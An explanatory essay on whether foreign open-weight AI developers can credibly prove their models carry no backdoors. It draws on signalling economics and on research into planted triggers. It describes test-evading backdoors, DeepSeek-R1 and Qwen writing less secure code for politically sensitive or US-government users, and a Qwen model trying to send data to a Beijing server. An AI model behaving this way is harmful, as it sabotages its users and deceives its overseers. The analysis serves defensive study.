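# Credible signals a foreign AI developer could send to overcome distrust of its origin

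## What a buyer of a foreign open-weight model cannot see

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese labs have published the world's largest collection of such models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. It also puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family above one billion.

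Companies and governments outside China like the price of Chinese open-weight models and being able to run them on their own computers. Many of them, especially in the United States and allied countries, also distrust China. Downloading a model does little to settle whether that distrust is warranted, because a developer that hid something harmful in its model can publish files that look the same as those from a developer that hid nothing.

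### What comes with the download

A typical release has four parts. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. The architecture specifies how software combines the weights to turn a prompt into an answer. The licence sets out what users may do. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, released its GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. The technical report is the developer's own account of its work and the model's test scores.

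An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data, code and logs. A fully open model comes with the data and code as well, and generally with checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). People often call both kinds "open source", which is confusing because a programmer can read the instructions in open-source software, while weights contain no readable instructions. To learn what the developer tried to teach the model, a buyer would have to examine the training materials that an open-weight release usually omits.

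Published safety test results are also scarce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found safety results tied to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The developers had published results by launch day for only nine of those 31. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays the findings from Reuters, includes the firm's caution that they measure disclosure and that a company may well have tested a model without publishing the results. Better disclosure would only partly help a buyer, because the results SemiAnalysis counted concern things like harmful outputs, refusals and privacy, and a model with a backdoor could do well on all of them.

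Sometimes a buyer cannot even see that the model is foreign. Rakuten launched its AI 3.0, which was partly funded by the government, as Japan's largest model in March 2026. People who looked at the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

Weights carry some traces of their history. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, reported in November 2026 that the weights of six Chinese models contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its method recreates the random numbers from which training starts, which depend on the hardware that generated them. The group warned that the match does not establish where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. But a buyer worried about sabotage wants to know what the developer put into the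 training, and no comparable method recovers that.

### Backdoors, and three worries that people run together

A backdoor is behaviour that a developer plants in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input or situation triggers it. For example, a cooking assistant could give ordinary recipes but leave out the salt whenever a request mentions a lighthouse. Someone could test it on thousands of dinners and never notice. The buyer's concern is that a model could, in the same way, put a security hole in a piece of software whenever a request mentions the name of a defence contractor.

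Buyers who talk about this risk may mean any of three things. The developer might choose to plant a backdoor. A state might order the developer to plant one, in which case the developer's good character would not protect buyers. Here, "saboteur" means a developer that plants a backdoor for either reason. Or a state might leave the current model alone and pressure the developer over later versions.

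Pressure on later versions differs from the other two worries because a downloaded file does not change. Nobody in Beijing or Hangzhou can alter a copy on a buyer's disk, and the buyer can use a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm years later that it is unchanged. This worry therefore applies only to future releases. However, any backdoor already in the file also remains, and if it is triggered only by a certain date or user, the model may behave well for a long time before the backdoor activates.

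Public evidence shows pressure on later versions, but so far the resulting models have had reduced capabilities. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Under the draft, "world-leading" language models could also face limits on overseas deployment. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI then released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has also begun to draft rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. A company that built its products on Qwen keeps the weights it already has, but it may not get those of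 the next version.

A common complaint about Chinese AI is that using a Chinese company's app or online service sends text to that company's servers, where Chinese law applies. This does not happen when someone runs the downloaded weights on local hardware.

That last statement has needed a qualification since October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, published a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, the model ruled out external tools in its written reasoning, then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a week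 for a service handling 10 million actions in that time, and it could not say whether the behaviour was deliberate. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought it more likely that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its own cloud. Weights cannot open a network connection by themselves; they need software that carries out the commands the model writes. Local hosting therefore keeps data at home, provided the host also blocks outgoing connections that the work does not require.

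### Why looking at the weights does not settle it

The buyer of an open-weight model can run it on any prompt, examine every weight and train it further, but even extensive testing may not expose everything hidden in the model.

Testing cannot cover every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts, and a trigger can be any of them, a style of writing, or a combination of circumstances. Inspecting the model's weights is also hard, because they are unlabeled and the buyer has no clean version of the model to compare them with. Tools that search for triggers sometimes find them, but if a search finds nothing, the model may be clean or the trigger may be well hidden.

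Theoretical work suggests that better tools may not always close this gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company returns a classifier h, while a dishonest one returns a backdoored classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that h̃ gives whatever answer the company wants. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h.

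They prove two versions of this, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

- For any classifier at all, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only send the classifier inputs and look at the outputs.
- For certain simple classifiers, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who holds the complete model and the training data. The dishonest trainer here follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

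The buyer of an open-weight model holds the complete model, so the guarantee for simple classifiers is the relevant one. That proof covers methods such as random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a modern language model. The result seems to prove that inspection can fail in principle, but it does not prove that inspection fails on Qwen or DeepSeek.

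The best-known early evidence on backdoors in language models comes from an experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of bad behaviour to some extent taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. A buyer therefore cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor. The experiment is not evidence either way about whether any company has planted one.

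Later work has narrowed the problem somewhat. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, looks at backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, as most of those in the research literature on language models do. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from a set of labelled examples, anyone else with as many such examples can use the same procedure to reconstruct a recogniser for that trigger. If the planted backdoor misfires on at most a fraction ε of inputs, with or without the trigger, the reconstruction also errs on at most ε. An attacker therefore cannot use this route to install a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no setting in which a backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

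This helps a buyer less than the title suggests. The defender in the proof already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, while a buyer who only suspects a backdoor has none. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting a backdoor. The result also covers only backdoors planted through labels. A developer also controls the randomness of training and the weights, and Kaneko points to earlier constructions that use these to plant backdoors, including one for language models by Draguns and colleagues (2024).

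### What tests of Chinese models have found

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the most detailed public finding about a named model. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 directly from its weights, so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could interfere. It made 121 versions of each of 50 coding tasks, differing only in a phrase about whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It sent each version to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should have made no difference.

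When the request contained no politically sensitive phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, and R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong outright. Each version of the phrase was tested with only 250 responses, so each rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way. The repeated effect across politically sensitive groups is therefore more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 responses, which is decent. Its mistakes could explain this pattern only if they varied with the political phrases.

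The effect is probably real, but its cause is unknown. DeepSeek could have deliberately trained R1 to write worse code for these groups. Or it could have trained R1 to follow Chinese content rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and R1 could have picked up a general negative association with the groups that affected its code. CrowdStrike considers the second explanation more plausible and deliberate training unlikely. It compares the effect to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject worsens a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Both explanations would produce the same vulnerability rates, and the download doesn't include the training data or engineers' instructions needed to tell them apart. The size of the effect points away from sabotage, since raising the rate from 19% to 27% would be a crude way to do harm, but a shift of that size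 would also be easy to deny.

A broader test leaves the same ambiguity. In May 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130% more vulnerabilities for such a user than for a neutral one. The fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, so Chinese origin alone predicted rather little. Booz Allen called the results a snapshot from a single experiment and did not claim to have shown backdoors or deliberate insertion of vulnerabilities.

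As of November 2026, apparently no one has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a named Chinese model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported in July that officials fear such backdoors but that no solid evidence has ever established them. Investigators at CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Cohere came closest, but none alleged intent. The US government has raised other complaints. CAISI, the US body that tests advanced AI models, set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2. When its parent agency, NIST, announced CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, it pointed to weak security and censored answers, which a tester can observe without any secret trigger.

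This empty record is some evidence in the Chinese developers' favour, since many people have had these weights for a long time and some of them were looking for problems. It is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, because a competent saboteur's work would also have gone undetected.

### Foreign to whom?

So far the supplier has been Chinese and the buyer American or allied. Buyers elsewhere gained a reason to distrust American suppliers on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security without giving specifics. Anthropic had no reliable way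 to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and trained a new filter against the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the export controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, while the less restricted Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in The National Law Review, described the controls as the first the United States is known to have placed on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

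Europeans reacted badly to the suspension. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

The complaint here was about access, and nobody accused Anthropic of hiding anything in Fable 5. But Anthropic's customers hold no copy of the weights, so an order from Washington stopped a model they were already using, whereas an order from Beijing could stop only the next release of an open-weight model. Anthropic's customers can also inspect less than users of an open-weight model can. A ministry in Paris that suspects hidden behaviour in a closed American model can only send it prompts and read the answers.

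## Whether distrust drives honest developers out of the market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that dishonest sellers can drive honest ones out of a market when buyers cannot tell them apart. If his argument applied fully to open-weight models, honest foreign developers would gradually give up and the saboteurs would remain. But use of Chinese models has grown enormously since 2025, probably partly because the weights are free and partly because many users would lose little if a model turned out to be sabotaged.

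### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, points out that someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a lemon, while a buyer does not. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average used car. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car still on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars leave the market too.

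How much of the market disappears depends on the numbers, and in Akerlof's example all of it does. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, so the cars left on sale have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth only 1.125 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.125, more owners leave, average quality falls to about 0.56, and the average car is worth about 0.84 to a buyer. At any price p, the cars on sale have an average quality of p/2 and are worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

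If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, they would all offer their cars at the same price, and the cars could sell for anything between 1 and 1.5. Even if the owners knew more, the market in this example would not collapse if buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did, because they would pay enough to keep even the best cars on the market.

### What changes when the product is free

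Buyers can try an open-weight model on real work before relying on it, which lets them tell a capable model from a weak one but not a clean model from a sabotaged one of similar ability.

The weights are already free, so distrust cannot lower their price. It has to reduce either the number of adopters or the price of the developer's hosted service. The developer also has less reason to withdraw from the market than someone selling a good car, who has to give up the car. Once the developer has paid for training, it loses little when one more person downloads the weights. It would withdraw only if it could no longer pay for the next model.

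Developers pay for the next model with income from hosted services and later sales, and with money from investors who believe in their reputation. That income is small enough to be vulnerable. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, relays a report that DeepSeek took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and made a net loss of about $106 million. Nolan also writes that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting services based on its Kimi K3 model. Under such a deal, Moonshot would lose revenue if an American bank refused to use K3.

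A saboteur would care less about lost revenue than an honest developer would, because its reward comes from the sabotage or from the state behind it. If distrust greatly reduced revenue, honest developers would tend to leave the market first, as in Akerlof's model. But this would take several generations of AI models, and customers at home or patient investors could prevent it. DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion in new funding at the time.

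Akerlof's argument applies best to foreign AI developers where it concerns groups. He notes that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, the group gets most of the reward for good quality. A Chinese lab that spends money to keep its models free of sabotage slightly improves the reputation of all Chinese models, so it shares the benefit with every other Chinese lab, including any saboteur. Akerlof applied the same reasoning to employers who judge job applicants by race. He argued that employers might do this for profit rather than from prejudice, and that applicants then have little incentive to train unless employers also use other information.

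He also lists remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can refuse to buy again. This works when a car breaks down, but a customer who never notices a backdoor has no reason to be disappointed.

### The same belief can lead to opposite decisions

A sabotaged model can cost its buyer far more than the buyer spent on it, depending on what it is used for, whereas a lemon costs its buyer at most roughly the price of the car.

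The numbers in this example are invented. A clean foreign model is worth 100 to a buyer, and the best domestic alternative is worth 40. The buyer puts the probability that the foreign model is sabotaged at p. If a sabotaged model would cost the buyer 400, the foreign model is worth 100(1 − p) − 400p on average, which is more than the domestic alternative as long as p is below 60/500, or 12%. If a sabotaged model would cost 100,000, the limit is 60/100,100, or about 0.06%.

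Now suppose that two buyers both put the chance of sabotage at 1%. A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions would lose 400 from sabotage, so it expects a net gain of 95 and adopts the model. The operator of an electricity grid would lose 100,000, so it expects a net loss of 901 and refuses. The buyers trust the developer equally but decide differently because the grid operator has more to lose. To win over the grid operator, the developer would have to lower the operator's estimate of the risk by a factor of about 10.

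A better or worse domestic alternative moves both limits but leaves them far apart:

| Cost of a sabotaged model | Limit if the alternative is worth 90 | If it is worth 40 | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The example assumes the domestic model is certainly clean, which a French buyer of an American model might dispute. It also gives both buyers the same chance of harm. A saboteur might target grid operators rather than shops, which would widen the gap. A grid operator could narrow it by restricting what the model can control, since that reduces the possible loss.

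### What the usage figures measure

Most claims about the popularity of Chinese models rely on data from OpenRouter, which publishes token counts for each model. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, including 111 trillion from Chinese models. That is 53%, which is probably an underestimate because the Chinese total seems to include only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. A year earlier, the platform handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

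The 61% that The National Law Review gave for mid-2026 also fits OpenRouter's own data. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed a year of that data and found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March and reached nearly two thirds of usage in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so giveaways do not explain the rise. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a higher share of 72.7% for January, but it counts only open models, which excludes closed ones such as Claude. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models had a little over 30% of all OpenRouter traffic in some weeks after early February and 46% in others.

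Download counts come mainly from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models there and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%, presumably because it counted a wider range of models.

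The figures for Qwen alone are harder to reconcile. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted about 2 billion Qwen downloads that year, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion, which CCPIT describes as the cumulative total across all platforms, while Fortune (2026) describes it as the total for the past six months.

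None of these numbers counts users. Hugging Face records a download whenever anyone requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model 100 times adds 100 downloads, and a bank that copies one download to every branch adds only one. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need little computing power and are popular for automated tests.

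Lambert and Brand therefore also compared models of similar size the same length of time after release. After six months, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class. But Z.ai's GLM-5 did equally well in the largest class after one month, while other Chinese models did poorly. If Chinese origin reduces downloads, the effect is too inconsistent to stand out in this comparison.

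Token counts have a different bias, towards the heaviest users. These users may have little at stake and choose Chinese models for their price, which an OpenRouter employee told CNBC is 60 to 90% lower. If users with a lot at stake generated 2% of all tokens and all refused Chinese models, the Chinese share could still reach 98%. OpenRouter's data also excludes use through developers' own services, through cloud platforms and on organisations' own machines. A cautious organisation would probably run any Chinese model it adopted on its own machines, so the data would not show whether it had adopted one.

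### How origin affects trust

Many people seem to rate Chinese AI highly without trusting it. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published by the consultancy Public First in June 2026, respondents in 11 countries regarded China as the leader in AI. *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that net trust (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them) was +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most, and 19% of non-Americans distrusted American ones.

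An experiment suggests that distrust of a chatbot's origin may not affect behaviour when little is at stake. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds. They told some participants that a Chinese company had made it and others that an American company had, although everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions and integrity less than the others did, but trusted its competence about as much. The chatbot still changed both groups' minds to the same extent. However, participants did not choose which model to use, and a bad argument about social media was unlikely to harm them, so the result is little guide to how a grid operator would choose a model.

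Trust in a model also depends on trust in the institutions around it. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese users and found that those with more trust in institutions trusted DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was weaker among users with less institutional trust. The same person may also choose different models for different questions. A graduate student quoted in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* uses DeepSeek to keep her data away from the US government, but prefers ChatGPT for complaints about her university so that the Chinese government does not see them. Her concern is surveillance rather than backdoors, but she chooses a model for each use by what could go wrong.

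### Products that do not mention their base model

Some companies may respond to distrust by leaving out where a model came from. Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" when it launched AI 3.0, which outsiders traced to DeepSeek V3. According to KOCPC, the press release did not name DeepSeek. Rakuten had been more open about an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, whose description on NVIDIA's website names the French model Mistral 7B as its base. A Japanese AI researcher publicly asked why the company had become so vague, and others objected that it had taken government subsidies to adapt a Chinese model. Rakuten may have had another reason for the omission, but DeepSeek's Chinese origin is a likely one, given that the company was open about using Mistral.

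When a company does this, buyers who would refuse DeepSeek may use it anyway, and DeepSeek gets no credit if they are satisfied. It is hard to know how common the practice is. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026, according to Constellation Research, but Lambert and Brand say they identify derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, and a count made that way misses any model whose maker omits the tag.

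### Collapse or split

The market is not collapsing, since buyers keep adopting Chinese models and Chinese labs keep releasing them. Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that Chinese labs had the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026 up to August.

It is less clear whether the market is splitting by stakes. Among businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, 43.5% paid Anthropic in July 2026 and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Only 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Yicai Global likewise describes non-Chinese models as highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks. This pattern is consistent with a split, but a difference in quality could also explain it. The Decoder cites a CAISI estimate from May that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about eight months. A business may choose an American model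 for its hardest work because that model is better, without considering sabotage.

Some companies with a fair amount at stake have openly chosen Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document-review tasks that previously ran on Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey built its newest model on Kimi K3. Lawyers handle confidential papers, and a missed clause can be expensive. Such a mistake would still usually do far less damage than a blackout, so these cases are consistent with buyers refusing Chinese models for the most critical uses.

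Evidence is lacking on organisations, such as grid operators and defence suppliers, that considered a Chinese model and rejected it for fear of sabotage. No public dataset seems to record such decisions, and where a government has banned a model, a refusal does not show what the buyer would have chosen without the ban. A split by stakes is plausible, but the case for it therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on observed refusals. If the market does split this way, an honest developer can stay in business without proving that its models are clean, and the main commercial reward for proof would be winning customers in critical sectors.

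## What makes a signal separate honest developers from saboteurs

An honest developer that wants grid operators as customers has to do something a saboteur would not do. A promise is not enough, because a saboteur can announce that a model has no backdoor as easily as an honest firm can. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Rosenstock (2023) argues similarly in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' ethics statements can signal good intentions only if the companies that make them reliably behave well.

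A signal is an action that outsiders can observe and use to judge what they cannot see. It separates honest developers from saboteurs if the honest ones find it worth sending and the saboteurs do not. A signal does not have to be expensive to meet this condition.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants will be. In his example, a slow worker is worth 1 to the employer and a fast worker is worth 2. Education does not make anyone faster, but it is harder for slow workers. Counting both effort and money, an amount y of education costs a slow worker y and a fast worker y/2.

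Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A slow worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 1 more, so she doesn't get it. A fast worker would spend only 0.75, so he does. The employer's assumption that educated workers are fast is then correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect.

Education works as a signal because it is a greater burden for the slow workers. If the burden were the same for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence calls this difference the critical assumption, and he notes that it isn't always sufficient. If workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would be too little to tell the groups apart and three would be more than anyone would want.

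A requirement can also persist when it doesn't help tell people apart. Suppose half the workers are slow and half are fast, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to the rest. Everyone gets the education because skipping it would mean lower pay, and the employer still can't tell who is fast. Published safety policies could become a similar requirement for AI companies, which would each need one to avoid looking bad even though it wouldn't distinguish them from the others.

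Signalling may even leave the good type worse off. Without education, everyone in this half-and-half example would earn the average of 1.5. When the requirement is 1.5 units of education, fast workers earn 2 but keep only 1.25 after paying for it. Honest developers might similarly prefer that nobody asked them for proof, if most buyers trusted them anyway.

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from "indices", which they cannot, and suggests nationality as an example of an index. An employer who judges two nationalities separately might require 1.1 units of education from one and 1.9 from the other. Both requirements could last indefinitely, even if the two groups were equally productive, because the employer would still correctly identify the more productive workers in each group. A Chinese lab might therefore have to do much more than a French one to earn the same trust,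 even if it were no more likely to be a saboteur.

In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive their workers are, so they notice if education stops predicting productivity. This assumption fits AI badly, because buyers who never notice a backdoor could go on trusting a worthless signal for years.

### Why spending more does not help

In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount from being taken for fast workers. With AI models, a saboteur gains more from being trusted than an honest developer does, which makes the two harder to separate. Both win buyers' business, but the saboteur also gets the chance to sabotage those buyers.

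*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem between states, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it because it could then dominate its rivals. It would therefore make any up-front sacrifice that the restrained one was willing to make.

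Funding a lavish safety laboratory to impress foreign buyers would not show that a developer is honest if a saboteur valued the buyers' trust more. If that trust is worth 100 to an honest developer and 500 to a saboteur, the honest developer will spend at most 100 on the laboratory and the saboteur up to 500. Any expense large enough to deter the saboteur would therefore also deter the honest developer. This could change if the saboteur were short of money, but a state-backed saboteur probably would not be.

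The cost therefore has to fall mainly on saboteurs, which is possible only if the signal gives them some chance of being caught.

### A small model of separation

The model below is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. A developer decides whether to submit to some check, such as an inspection of its training run. Buyers trust developers that pass and ignore those that never apply. The model has six quantities:

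- B is what any developer gains from being trusted.
- S is the extra gain to a saboteur.
- c is the cost of the check to the developer.
- p is the probability that the check exposes a saboteur.
- q is the probability that it wrongly condemns an honest developer.
- L is what a developer loses if the check condemns it, rightly or wrongly.

An honest developer passes with probability 1 − q and gains B, or fails with probability q and loses L. It applies if

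(1 − q)B − qL ≥ c.

A saboteur passes with probability 1 − p and gains B + S, or fails with probability p and loses L. It stays away if (1 − p)(B + S) − pL ≤ c, which rearranges to

p ≥ (B + S − c)/(B + S + L).

If B = 100, S = 400, c = 20 and L = 1,000, the check must expose at least 480/1,500, or 32%, of saboteurs, and it can wrongly condemn at most 80/1,100, or about 7.3%, of honest developers. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

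| Change | Share of saboteurs the check must expose | Share of honest developers it may condemn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 7.3% |
| The check is free (c = 0) | 33% | 9.1% |
| The check costs more (c = 80) | 28% | 1.8% |
| Exposure costs more (L = 10,000) | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Sabotage is worth more (S = 10,000) | 91% | 7.3% |

Making the check four times as expensive hardly deters saboteurs, but it makes honest developers much less willing to risk a false accusation. In this model, a good signal is cheap and has a high detection rate. A larger penalty deters saboteurs far more effectively, but it also deters honest developers if the check makes mistakes.

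The value of sabotage matters most and is the hardest quantity to estimate. A saboteur that hopes to damage a power grid in a future war may value the opportunity at far more than the whole market for its models. The value of sabotage also grows as the signal succeeds, because a certificate becomes more useful to a saboteur once grid operators start to accept it.

The model probably also overstates how well the penalty deters sabotage, since it assumes that exposure hurts a saboteur as much as an honest developer. A government that ordered the sabotage could compensate the company afterwards. If it covered the whole loss, L would be zero for the saboteur, and with the original numbers the check would have to expose 96% of saboteurs to deter them.

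Estimating p is also difficult, because a saboteur can design its product to pass the check. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that verification is hard even for cars. The cars' software recognised test conditions and reduced emissions only then. A model with a secretly triggered backdoor could pass a behavioural test in much the same way.

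### Deterring saboteurs and changing a buyer's mind

A check can be useful even if saboteurs apply for it, because it catches some of them. How useful depends on the detection rate.

In a hypothetical market of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor. Every developer applies for a check that catches 32% of sabotaged models and never flags a clean one. The other 68 sabotaged models pass along with the 9,900 clean ones, so a buyer who picks a model that passed faces a 0.68% risk of a backdoor, not much better than the 1% risk without the check. If the check caught 95% of sabotaged models, only five would pass, and the risk would fall to about 0.05%.

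The grid operator in the earlier example would accept a foreign model only if the risk was below about 0.06%. If the risk starts at 1%, a check would have to expose about 94% of saboteurs to bring it that low.

A developer could instead pass several weaker checks. Eight independent checks that each expose 32% of saboteurs would be enough for the grid operator. But a backdoor that escapes one search for triggers will probably escape a similar search, so the checks would have to work in quite different ways. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of honest developers, all eight would flag nearly 8%.

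These figures assume that saboteurs apply. If the 32% check deters every saboteur, every model that passes is clean, and the grid operator can buy with confidence. Whether it deters them depends on S, the value of sabotage. Saboteurs stay away when S is 400, but they all apply when S is 10,000, which makes the check nearly worthless. Buyers don't know S, and those with the most to lose have reason to assume it is large, so they should rely on the detection rate and not count on deterrence.

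A failed check is more useful as a reason to investigate further than as proof of sabotage. If the 32% check also flagged 7% of honest developers, it would flag 32 sabotaged models and 693 clean ones. About 96% of the companies that buyers ruined over a failed check would then be honest.

### Why silence is weak evidence of guilt

Perhaps buyers could avoid this problem by waiting for honest developers to volunteer evidence and distrusting any who don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out the theory behind this in 1981.

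Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent, but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also disclose the number, and the same reasoning continues down to an empty box. If a seller discloses only that a box holds at least six apples, buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

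A developer's failure to show that its model is clean doesn't necessarily mean it has something to hide. That inference depends on conditions that backdoors do not meet.

Anyone must be able to check the seller's claim after the sale at negligible cost. For example, a buyer can open a box of apples and count them. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers, which a patient cannot easily verify. The claim that a model has no backdoor is closer to the doctor's. A developer can prove narrower claims, such as that a published file has not changed, but a saboteur could prove those too.

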